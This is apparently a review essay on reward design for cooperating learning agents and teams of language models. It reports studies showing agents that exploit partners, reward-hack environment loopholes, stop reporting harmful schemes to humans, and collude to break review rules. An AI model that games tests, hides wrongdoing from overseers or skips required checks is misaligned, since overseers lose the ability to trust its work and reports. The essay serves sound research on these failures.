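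The best weights also depend on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is 3 points ahead, so guilt lowers its payoff from 0 to −3β. This is worse than the −1 for mutual cooperation only if β is above one-third, far more than 0.05. Envy lowers the victim's payoff from −3 to −3 − 3α, so the fear of cooperating alone remains, and the two penalties can at best turn the game into a stag hunt.

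### Learning what to pay others

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents reward each other instead of giving them a preference for equality. Their method, LIO, gives each agent an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that sets how much to reward each of the other agents for what they have just done. Each agent then learns from its own payoff plus the rewards it receives from the others.

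A simpler design would add "give a reward" to each agent's list of actions. But giving a reward immediately reduces the giver's own reward, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards within one episode, so the total includes the giver's loss but leaves out any benefit that comes in later episodes.

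LIO therefore trains the incentive function across two episodes. The agents play one episode, and each recipient updates its policy using the payments it received. They then play another with the updated policies, and the giver adjusts its incentive function to increase

(its own payoff in the second episode) − c × (the payments it made in the first)

where c sets the cost of paying. To find the direction of the adjustment, LIO uses the chain rule from calculus:

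∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ)

Jᵢ is the giver's payoff in the second episode, ηᵢ contains the settings of the giver's incentive function, and θ′ⱼ is recipient j's updated policy. The first factor measures how changing the incentive function alters what the recipient learns, and the second measures how that learning affects the giver's payoff.

Suppose a giver earns 10 whenever its partner pulls a lever. If paying 0.1 more makes the partner two percentage points more likely to pull the lever after its next update, the giver expects to gain 0.2. Raising the payment is worthwhile if the increase costs less than this gain.

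This example resembles Escape Room, one of the games used to test LIO. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and an agent loses 1 for every move. The best possible total is 9 with two players, and 8 in a three-player version where two must pull the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate, and adding a "give a reward" action helped in only some of the 20 runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they earned more than inequity-averse agents and almost as much as a centrally trained pair.

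Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, for a combined payoff near −2. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected, for a combined payoff near −3. A payment just above 1 is enough to make the partner prefer cooperating, for −3, to defecting, for −2. If the payments were real money, both agents could still be better off than under mutual defection. In LIO, however, the payment only changes the recipient's training signal, so the recipient's owner would be left with the payoff of −3. Yang and colleagues say that preventing this kind of misuse is an open problem.

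Learned incentives can also become mis-specified. During Cleanup training, the researchers tested the picker's incentive function on scripted partners. For most of training, the function rewarded removing waste much more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses, probably because the picker's real partner no longer missed and so recent training did not reinforce the distinction. A partner that was still exploring could have learned to collect these rewards without cleaning anything.

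### A fixed token of thanks

Phan and colleagues' method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), needs no learned incentive function. At each step, every agent checks whether its situation is improving, either by comparing its latest reward with its average so far or by using its predictions of future reward. If its situation is at least as good as expected, it sends each neighbour a token worth a fixed amount, x. Each neighbour replies with +x if it is also doing well, counting the token, and with −x if it is doing badly.

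The replies make the scheme reciprocal. If both agents cooperate, each gets a token and a positive reply, for a total of R + 2x. If one defects, it sends a token and gets a negative reply, for T − x, while the cooperator keeps the token, for S + x. If both defect and neither is satisfied, they exchange nothing and each gets P. When several neighbours send tokens, an agent counts only the largest, as *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) explains. All the tokens have the same value, so the agent adds x only once.

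Phan and colleagues report significantly more cooperation with MATE than with earlier peer incentives in three social dilemmas. MATE is also easier to use than LIO because an agent does not need to see the others' actions or know how they learn, but the designer has to choose x.

### When the payoffs outgrow the incentive

Cooperation has to be at least as good as defection whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator, this means R + 2x ≥ T − x, or x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, it means S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. MATE therefore needs

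x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

With the payoffs above, the two terms are 1 and 1/3, so a token of 1 is just enough. If all the payoffs are ten times as large, the token has to be 10. The table shows what an agent gets if the designer leaves the token at 1.

| Payoffs | The other agent | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Original | Defects | −2 | −2 |
| Ten times larger | Cooperates | −8 | −1 |
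| Ten times larger | Defects | −29 | −20 |

The larger game is the same dilemma in different units, but the token is now too small to matter. This could happen if a company started measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds, or if demand raised the value of everything the agents produced.

LIO has a similar weakness. Its designers capped payments at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent needs a little over 1 to make cooperating worthwhile. If the payoffs were ten times larger, the agent would need a little over 10, which exceeds the cap. Inequity aversion is less sensitive to scale because its penalties grow with the reward gaps, but its weights must still suit the game. Adding the same amount to every payoff does less harm than scaling them, since it leaves the gaps and MATE's threshold unchanged.

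Many learning algorithms already standardise their returns, much as GRPO does with its scores. This keeps an ordinary learner's updates the same when payoffs grow, but the learner still learns to defect. Standardising after the tokens are added does not help MATE either, because it shrinks the payoffs and the tokens by the same factor. Rescaling the payoffs before adding the tokens might work better, although the scale would be hard to estimate if the agents always got the same payoff.

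### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace the fixed token with an amount that depends on the rewards themselves. In their method, DRIVE, an agent i whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward, uᵢ, to its neighbours. Each neighbour j subtracts this from its own average reward so far in that stage of training, ūⱼ, and sends back the difference:

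Δᵢⱼ = ūⱼ − uᵢ

A negative difference means that the sender is earning more than its neighbour usually does. Each agent then learns from

uᵢ − min(Δⱼᵢ) + min(Δᵢⱼ)

The first minimum covers the differences it calculated for others, and the second covers those it received. Either term is zero if there was no exchange in that direction.

Suppose one agent always defects against a cooperator. The defector gets 0, a good result, so it sends 0. The cooperator has been getting −3, so it replies with the difference, −3 − 0 = −3. The defector then learns from 0 − 3 = −3 and the cooperator from −3 + 3 = 0, so the exchange has swapped T and S. If both agents cooperate or both defect, their rewards match their averages, so the differences are zero and the exchange leaves their rewards unchanged.

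| The other agent | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Defects | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 in both rows, which removes both greed and fear. If the payoffs are ten times larger, cooperating is better by 20. The two minus signs matter when implementing the method. In a short conference version of the paper, Altmann and colleagues print the formula with the signs reversed, which would give the defector +3 and its victim −6.

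These figures assume that the victim's average has already fallen to −3. If two agents cooperate for 99 rounds and one defects in the 100th, the victim's average falls only to −1.02, so the defector gets −1.02 in that round, compared with −1 for cooperating. The penalty for a single defection is tiny at first, though the victim's lower average also reduces what the defector gets in later rounds. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that DRIVE would respond to repeated exploitation rather than to one unlucky result.

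Breaking out of mutual defection is much more rewarding. If both agents have defected for 99 rounds and one then cooperates, the cooperator gets −0.99 instead of −2. DRIVE therefore gives agents a strong incentive to cooperate and a weaker one to avoid occasional lapses.

Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperating is the best choice in the modified prisoner's dilemma, but not that learning agents will converge on it.

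### Tests with changing rewards

The researchers tested DRIVE on four games, which were a 150-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, Coin with two agents, Coin with four, and a version of Harvest with 12. In Coin, an agent gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In this version of Harvest, agents could briefly freeze each other instead of imposing fines. The researchers ran each method 20 times, for 4,000 epochs (stages of training) of ten episodes each. Because the rewards were changing, they measured cooperation by behaviour, such as the share of coins collected by the agent of the matching colour.

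With the original rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. They were the two most cooperative methods in both versions of Coin and in Harvest, with DRIVE slightly ahead in four-agent Coin and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the rewards in four ways. The last column shows MATE's formula applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

| Change | What multiplies the payoffs | Token MATE needs |
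|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | Rises from 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | Falls from 1 to about 0.02 | 1 to 0.02 |
| Steps | Starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs | 10 to 14 |
| Fading wave | Swings between zero and a shrinking peak | 0 to 1 |

The first three changes had no significant effect on how DRIVE learned. The fading wave caused occasional dips in cooperation when the multiplier was close to zero, which by the formula happened around epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927. All four payoffs are almost equal at those points, so the agents can learn little from the difference between cooperating and defecting. Altmann and colleagues say that cooperation recovered quickly, but they do not report how many epochs it took.

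MATE, with a token of 1, withstood only the steady increase in Harvest. In every other case its cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below that of ordinary learners. LIO withstood all four changes in four-agent Coin but did much worse elsewhere. Inequity-averse agents never beat ordinary learners in either version of Coin.

MATE's failure under exponential decay is surprising because its token always met the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, but a token can probably also be too large. When the payoffs have shrunk to a fiftieth of their original size, a victim of defection loses only about 0.06. A token of 1 outweighs that loss, so the victim may count itself better off and reply with a positive token, which rewards the defector. The formula omits this case because it assumes that victims always send negative replies.

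These results are good evidence that fixed incentives are fragile and that DRIVE is not fragile in the same way, but weaker evidence that DRIVE is the best remedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a token of 1 only just met the threshold, so any increase in the payoffs made it too small. The inequity-averse agents used weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games. The stepwise test began with payoffs already ten times larger and then raised them by only 8% to 10% at each step. It therefore shows that DRIVE works at a different scale, but not how it would respond to a sudden tenfold change after the agents had learned to cooperate.

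It would be fairer to compare DRIVE with methods that adapt the token. *MEDIATE* (2024) is designed to remove the need to set MATE's token in advance. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026), in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, also adjust the token during training, and report that their version learned faster than MATE in a four-agent environment. The DRIVE experiments include neither method.

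### Silence and false reports

DRIVE relies on honest messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector that sends no request avoids the penalty and leaves its victim with −3. It keeps its payoff of 0, which is better than the −1 an honest cooperator gets. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the silent agent loses the benefits of the exchange. But the advantage is temporary mainly because the uncompensated victim will learn to defect as well.

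The defector gains even more by lying about its reward. If it reports −10 instead of 0, its victim replies with −3 + 10 = 7. The defector then learns from a reward of 7 and the victim from −10. A neighbour can also cheat by understating its own average, which raises its own reward and lowers the sender's by the same amount.

Larger groups give some protection because DRIVE uses the lowest reply. A defector that sends honest requests is still penalised if one exploited neighbour answers truthfully. But the same rule lets a single liar punish an honest cooperator by sending a very negative reply. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

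In the experiments, the software sent every message automatically, so the agents could not learn to lie. But an owner who controlled one agent's software could exploit the others without sending false messages. Suppose its agent defects and honestly reports its payoff of 0, but trains only on that payoff and ignores the replies. Its victim still adds 3 to its own reward and learns from 0, which is better than the −2 it would get by defecting. The victim therefore has an incentive to keep cooperating, while its owner receives −3 each round. To prevent this, the agents would have to transfer something of real value, or the owners would need a way to check how each agent was trained.

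### Agents that earn different amounts

DRIVE treats earning more than a neighbour as a sign of exploitation. Sometimes an agent earns more because it is faster or has an easier job. Suppose two delivery robots work on separate routes and do not affect each other. One regularly earns 10 and the other 4, and both are satisfied, so both send requests. The faster robot then learns from

10 − (10 − 4) + (4 − 10) = −2

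and the slower one from 4 + 6 + 6 = 16. If the faster robot slowed down until it also earned 4, its training reward would rise from −2 to 4, although the two robots' combined earnings would fall from 14 to 8. The averages protect an agent from a penalty for one lucky result, but not from a penalty for being consistently better.

DRIVE's theory assumes that the agents are alike and that any change multiplies or shifts everyone's rewards by the same amount. Worn sensors, one of the researchers' reasons for studying changing rewards, could easily break this assumption. If two agents are cooperating at −1 each and a fault makes one of them record −2, the faulty agent learns from 0 and the healthy one from −3, the same reward that DRIVE gives a lone defector.

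## Is one shared reward enough to train a team of language models?

A developer that owns every agent in a team does not need peer incentives, because it can give all the agents the same reward. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. CCPO, SHARP and COSAC estimate what each agent contributed, because a shared score is noisy and can lead some agents to contribute little. Other researchers give every agent the team's score unchanged and rely on extensive training to average out the noise. Their results show that a shared reward can produce useful teamwork, but they do not show that estimating each agent's contribution would be a worse use of the same computation.

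### The StarCraft precedent

The case for a plain shared reward began with simulated battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two older studies, by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022), agents that learned independently from the team reward alone matched specialised credit-assignment methods on the same battles. These agents shared one set of parameters and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.

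That result may not carry over to language models. PPO normally trains a second network to predict future reward, so it can give different credit to a good move and a bad move in the same battle. GRPO with a single final score cannot make that distinction, and a team's attempt can run to millions of tokens.

### One advantage for a whole company

General Reasoning tried this on a large scale with Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. For each task, a lead agent called the CEO can choose up to eight specialist agents, such as a data engineer or a tester. All the agents have the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and written so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read a teammate's full record.

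Training compares 16 team attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is the sum of its agents' rewards, and every token those agents wrote gets the same advantage. Suppose half of the attempts produce a program that passes 60% of its tests and the other half produce one that passes 40%, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. A specialist that did nothing useful in a 60% attempt gets the same +1 as the agent that wrote most of the program, while an excellent tester in a 40% attempt gets −1. The method relies on useful habits appearing more often in the better attempts, so that these errors average out over many attempts. The Kimi Team avoided the problem by freezing the sub-agents, but General Reasoning trained all of the agents.

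The reward includes more than the result of the task. Agents lose reward for malformed or failed tool calls, and training ignores the tokens of an agent that gets stuck repeating itself. Each attempt also has a hiring budget of between zero and eight specialists, with a penalty proportional to the number of unfilled places. This penalty could explain why trained teams hire many specialists, whether or not the specialists improve the results.

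### Making parallel work pay

A team score alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel. If one agent finishes a program in ten hours and a team finishes it in four, both get full marks. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a time limit and counted the reward the team had earned by then.

Suppose a task has 100 tests and one agent can get 10 of them to pass per hour. A team of three agents works three times as fast but spends the first half hour planning.

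| Time limit | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed by the team |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 45 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

The time limit makes teamwork worthwhile only if it is long enough for the agents to recover the time they spend planning. General Reasoning began with a limit of two hours and raised it steadily to just over five.

The reward must also give partial credit for unfinished work, or most attempts would score zero. The developers therefore favoured tasks with a natural measure of progress, such as the share of tests passed, the value of an investment portfolio or the points scored so far in a game.

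Two teams that complete a task within the limit get the same reward, even if one takes twice as long. In a typical training step, 35% to 50% of attempts ran until the limit. Zarov and colleagues do not report a training run without the limit, so its separate effect is unknown.

### What the trained teams could do

The model first learned from 38,374 examples produced by another language model, then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks from 147 environments. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after. This average covers four hiring budgets, apparently including a single agent, so it measures the effect of training, not how much better a team does than one agent.

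To measure that advantage, Zarov and colleagues tested the finished model alone and with different hiring budgets. With a budget of eight hires, the model scored higher than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average difference over all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. The table shows some of these results and two further comparisons. In the "equal tokens" column, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In the last column, eight agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

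| Benchmark (%) | Alone | Two hires | Four hires | Eight hires | Alone, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
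| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Teams did best on work they could divide, such as research reports and professional tasks. Adding agents did not always help, since proof scores peaked at four hires.

Hiring did not improve coding results overall. With eight hires, the team solved six fewer of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks than the lone agent, and two fewer of the 51 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. With two hires, it solved four more SWE-Bench Pro tasks than the lone agent, but that could easily be chance on a test this small with one attempt per task. On a third coding benchmark, the scores were almost the same (30.6% alone and 31.2% with eight hires).

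Putting a model in this kind of team does not help by itself. Zarov and colleagues tested two models that had not trained in the same arrangement, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small. The models' average scores were 2.7 and 5.2 points lower, respectively, than when they worked alone. Training with a shared reward therefore seems to have taught Avalon-M1-Mini something about using a team, although part of what it learned may be familiarity with the particular tools.

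### One agent with the same number of tokens

Teams also use more computation, which could explain their higher scores. On the 11 benchmarks where the eight-hire team beat the lone agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Counting only the benchmarks that the team won overstates the team's advantage. Across all 14 benchmarks that include this comparison, the published scores average 52.2% for the lone agent, 55.5% for the eight separate agents, 55.9% for the single agent with equal tokens and 56.3% for the team. By this measure, the single agent with equal tokens recovers nine-tenths of the gain.

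The team's clearer advantage was speed. The single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long on average (for example, 132 minutes per proof problem instead of 48). The separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team, because the system had to wait for the slowest agent and then for the copy that chose an answer. These times are calculated at a fixed processing speed, so server load doesn't distort the comparison, but they are not the times a user would have experienced.

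On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the lone agent progressed faster at first. Teams with two and four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours and finished 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead. The eight-hire team finished slightly behind the lone agent.

All of these comparisons use one trained model, and about 90% of its training tokens came from team attempts. They show how well that model works alone, but not how well it would have worked if General Reasoning had used the same computation to train it alone. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not afford the extra run. They also did not train a team with individual credit, so their study shows that a team can learn useful habits without estimates of each agent's contribution, but those estimates might still have produced a better team.

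### More offers of help, and more checking

During training, the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% at the start to almost 60% near the end. The average attempt grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, which gave agents more time to make an offer. But if offers had continued at the same hourly rate, the longer attempts would have raised the share only to about 18%, so most of the increase needs another explanation. The share includes attempts where an agent mentioned a plan to help only in its private reasoning, so it does not measure how much help teammates received.

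Peer review is a less clear case. The share of teams in which at least one agent judged another's work rose from 40% to 67%, but longer attempts alone could have raised it to about 62%. The number of tokens agents spent on reviews per hour, a better sign of change, roughly tripled.

Teams also became more centralised. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. They did most of the building themselves, spending 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. The share of opening plans that divided the program into parts fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. This may be an efficient way to avoid conflicting changes, but a team with one hard-working agent and several lazy ones might look the same, and role counts alone are not enough to tell which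 explanation is right.

### Cooperation outside the training tasks

Working for a shared reward did not make the agents more cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues tested saved versions of the model on games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, each agent chooses how much of its money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Without punishment for those who gave little, average giving peaked at 81% of the agents' money at training step 100 and fell to 31% at step 150. It recovered to 50–53% by the end, about the same as at step 50. When agents could punish each other, giving stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

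In a stag hunt for eight agents, which needed at least six to choose stag to succeed, the share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of hare's guaranteed payoff, but no more often to self-interest. Such caution can reinforce itself. An agent that chooses stag is almost certain to succeed if each of its seven teammates independently does the same with probability 0.98, but has only about a one in three chance if that probability is 0.56.

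Some changes were for the better. In a game between two teams, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12% near the end. The agents kept most of the freed tokens for themselves or gave them to their own team, and put almost none into a fund that would have benefited both teams.

### Refusing without reporting

In three further tests, the agents could take part in something harmful or report it to humans. In one, they could take control from a human committee. In another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. In the third, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. Zarov and colleagues ran each test 30 times at each of ten checkpoints.

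| Test | Harmful action | Reported to humans at step 50 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did so | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 onwards |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, then 0–3% |
| False safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest point, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

The agents kept refusing throughout, but in two of the three tests their reporting fell and did not recover. In the third, reporting recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. For example, in the takeover test, about nine in ten agents or more considered overriding the committee and decided against it, but hardly any told the independent inspector.

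Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. The time limit might also have discouraged agents from doing anything that did not raise the score, or the decline could be a general effect of this much reinforcement learning. Attributing it to the shared reward would require running the same tests on a model trained alone or with individual credit. The earliest checkpoint tested was step 50, so the experiments also do not show how the model behaved before this training.

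General Reasoning designed these tests and ran them on its own model. The result is unfavourable to the company, so it is unlikely to have simply chosen flattering tests, but independent researchers would need to repeat the tests before drawing firm conclusions.

### Loopholes in the training tasks

A shared reward can be no more reliable than the score it is based on. During training, General Reasoning made 305 corrections to the code of 114 environments to fix technical faults and loopholes that allowed reward hacking. The most common loophole, found in 60 environments, was feedback that revealed part of the reference answer or the hidden tests. In other environments, agents could find a finished solution in the material around the task. Some agents were supposed to write a program from scratch but wrote one that passed the work to an existing tool. A few agents stored answers to known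 test cases instead of solving the problem.

Some environments also gave a high score for a constant answer. In one, agents had to build a program that runs other programs. A version that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that result. Closing one loophole often led agents to another, so the developers recommend checking the property the task is meant to test rather than blocking tricks one at a time.

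When the whole team shares one advantage, a loophole found by one agent also reinforces everything its honest teammates wrote. Individual credit would not solve this, because most of the reward would go to the agent that found the loophole. The audit does not compare the two schemes, so it cannot show which leads to more hacking, but it does show why scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence of improvement than rising rewards in training.

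### Learning to share without a leader

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four identical agents and compared them with agents trained alone. The Avalon-M1 study lacks this comparison, though it used much larger models. The teams in *s³* had no leader, assigned roles or turn order, and each agent decided for itself when to send and read messages. Agents in both conditions had the same number of individual attempts in training and the same token allowance per agent.

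The team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half of its tokens gets 0.875, and a team that fails gets 0 however little it used. Training turns this reward into a single advantage for the whole team, as in Avalon-M1.

In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team had to list all the numbers in order. With the shared reward, teams succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent earned a reward only for submitting a correct list itself, success fell to 13%. The individual reward turned the cooperative task into a social dilemma because sending a number helped only the sender's teammates. Agents learned to wait for messages before sending any, and many eventually sent nothing.

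This is strong evidence against a local reward, but it is little evidence about the methods that estimate contributions. A difference reward, for example, would give an agent full credit for sending its number, because the team cannot complete the list without it.

In the other task, agents had to find the exit from a branching set of rooms. Any agent could succeed alone, but the team could use messages to avoid searching the same rooms twice. Disabling messages lowered success by 19 percentage points. The individual reward worked about as well as the shared one, because a teammate's report could help the agent that received it reach the exit.

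The advantage over agents trained alone was smaller. With four agents, it was not statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the team succeeded about seven percentage points more often. The agents had first learned from demonstrations, and only the teams' demonstrations included messages. Without demonstrations, the four-agent team had no significant advantage, so the shared reward was not enough by itself in this task.

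Larger teams also had more difficulty. To complete the list of numbers, an agent in a team of N must receive N − 1 messages. If each message arrives and is correctly recorded with probability 0.95, an agent has the whole list 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% in a team of 16. The trained teams still did well compared with the alternatives at eight agents, but every method performed poorly at 16.

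Jha and colleagues trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on only two tasks, with a single run per condition. Their study therefore shows that learned coordination can beat independent attempts with the same budget, but not how often it does so in realistic work.

### Adding a reward for each role

A third design keeps the team reward and adds a reward for doing one's own job. In Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, the reward for agent i at each turn is

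rᵢ = α × team reward + role rewardᵢ

with α set to 1. For programming, one agent writes code and another writes tests. The team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the code passes. The programmer's role reward depends mostly on the same share, with small amounts for code that compiles and runs. The tester's depends on whether a correct reference program passes the tests it wrote.

Suppose the code compiles, runs and passes 60% of the trusted tests. The programmer's role reward is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, for a total of 1.28. If the tester's role reward is 0.9, its total is 1.5. The role reward gives the tester useful feedback even when the programmer does badly, which a team reward alone would not do. But a correct program also passes a test that checks nothing, so the designer has to make sure the tests can detect faults.

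The method, AT-GRPO, also changes how training compares attempts. At each turn, an agent writes four possible replies to the same situation, and training compares those four. This avoids comparing replies to different messages, but it requires a score at every turn. The highest-scoring reply becomes part of the conversation.

The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The first column is a single agent trained with GRPO, and the others are pairs of agents. The AT-GRPO results are for the version in which both agents share weights.

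| Task (%) | Single agent, GRPO | Pair, no training | Pair, ordinary GRPO | Pair, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The gain on Sokoban is far too large to be chance, and on the programming and mathematics tests the pair did worse after ordinary GRPO training than with no training. These comparisons vary how training groups the replies but keep the rewards the same, so they are evidence for grouping comparable replies together. They do not show how much the role rewards contributed.

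They also don't compare a pair with a single agent at equal computation. On programming and mathematics, the single agent answered once, while the pair could revise its work for up to four turns. Zhao and colleagues also let the single agent revise its answers, but its performance did not improve, so the extra turns alone may not explain the pair's advantage.

Another test shows more clearly that agents need to train together. In the route-planning task, two agents using a smaller model reached 16% as a pair after training separately and 96% after training together. Swapping the roles of the jointly trained agents reduced the 96% to 6%, so each had learned a distinct job.

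The three designs differ in so many ways that their scores cannot settle which reward is best.

| | Avalon-M1 | s³ | Stronger-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Team's total, minus penalties for tool errors and unfilled places | Team success, minus a cost for tokens | Team reward plus a role reward |
| What shares one advantage | All tokens in a team attempt | All tokens in a team attempt | One agent's reply in one turn |
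| Organisation | A leader hires specialists | No leader or roles | Roles set by the designer |
| Agents in the main tests | Up to nine | Four in training, up to 16 in testing | Two |
| Largest model (parameters) | 120 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |

### A comparison at equal computation

To settle the dispute, researchers could train copies of the same model on the same tasks, changing only the reward. One copy would learn in a team with the plain shared reward, another with a difference reward for each agent, and a third with role rewards added to the team's score. All the teams would have the same size, tools, time limit and hiring rules. Another copy would learn alone.

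Every copy would need the same total computation, including any reruns used to estimate credit. SHARP's reruns nearly doubled the time for each training batch, so a team with a plain reward could have used that time for almost twice as many attempts. Doubling the attempts reduces the random error in an average by about 29%, so credit estimates that double the computation must reduce it by more than that to be worthwhile. They are more likely to do so in a large team, so a fair test should cover several team sizes.

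The researchers would then test all the copies on new tasks with equal numbers of tokens, and record the time each took. They would compare the teams with one agent thinking for longer, and with a selector that picks the best answer from agents working separately. If the copy trained alone did as well as the teams in these conditions, the main benefit of a team would be speed. If the plain reward worked as well as individual credit at every team size, the extra estimates would be unnecessary. Each version would need several training runs, because the differences in the existing studies are often only a few percentage points.

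The same copies could also take the tests of reporting to humans. If reporting fell as much in the copy that trained alone as in the teams, the shared reward would be an unlikely cause. If it fell only in the teams with a plain shared reward, individual credit might be worth the extra effort even if it didn't raise scores.

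## Can a group reward lead agents to break rules together?

A shared reward gives agents a reason to help each other, even in ways that the rules forbid. Suppose two agents, a programmer and a reviewer, each earn 10 if they deliver a program on time, and the rules require the reviewer to run a slow test before approving the program. If the test would make them miss the deadline, both earn 10 when the reviewer skips it and nothing when the reviewer runs it. The designer added the reviewer to check the programmer's work, but the shared reward gives both agents a reason to skip the test.

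Three kinds of experiments address this question. In the first, researchers change the reward used in training, which changes the model itself. In the second, they leave the model unchanged and tell it in its instructions how it can earn points. In the third, an agent sees a teammate break a rule and may copy it. Only the first kind can show that a group reward teaches a model to break rules, but most of the evidence so far comes from the other two.

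### Two agents that check each other's work

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested a stated incentive in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two language models work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent completes its own task, such as testing code or searching a database, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of that work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reused the game in *PROVE* and explained that no agent could meet this condition, because the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, while the logs typically had 3,000 to 17,000. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject every time.

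Both agents got a bonus of 10 points for each verdict that was right about the work, whichever of them had given it. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it without the log earns each agent 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model that Luo and colleagues used solved about 87% of its tasks. At that rate, each agent earns the following on average.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
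|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points whatever the partner does. An agent would have the same incentive to accept if it earned points only for its own verdict, so the incentive to break the rule does not depend on sharing the bonus. However, sharing gives each agent another 7.4 points if its partner accepts, and therefore a reason to persuade its partner to do so. To measure the effect of sharing, researchers would have to compare this game with one that rewards each agent only for its own verdicts.

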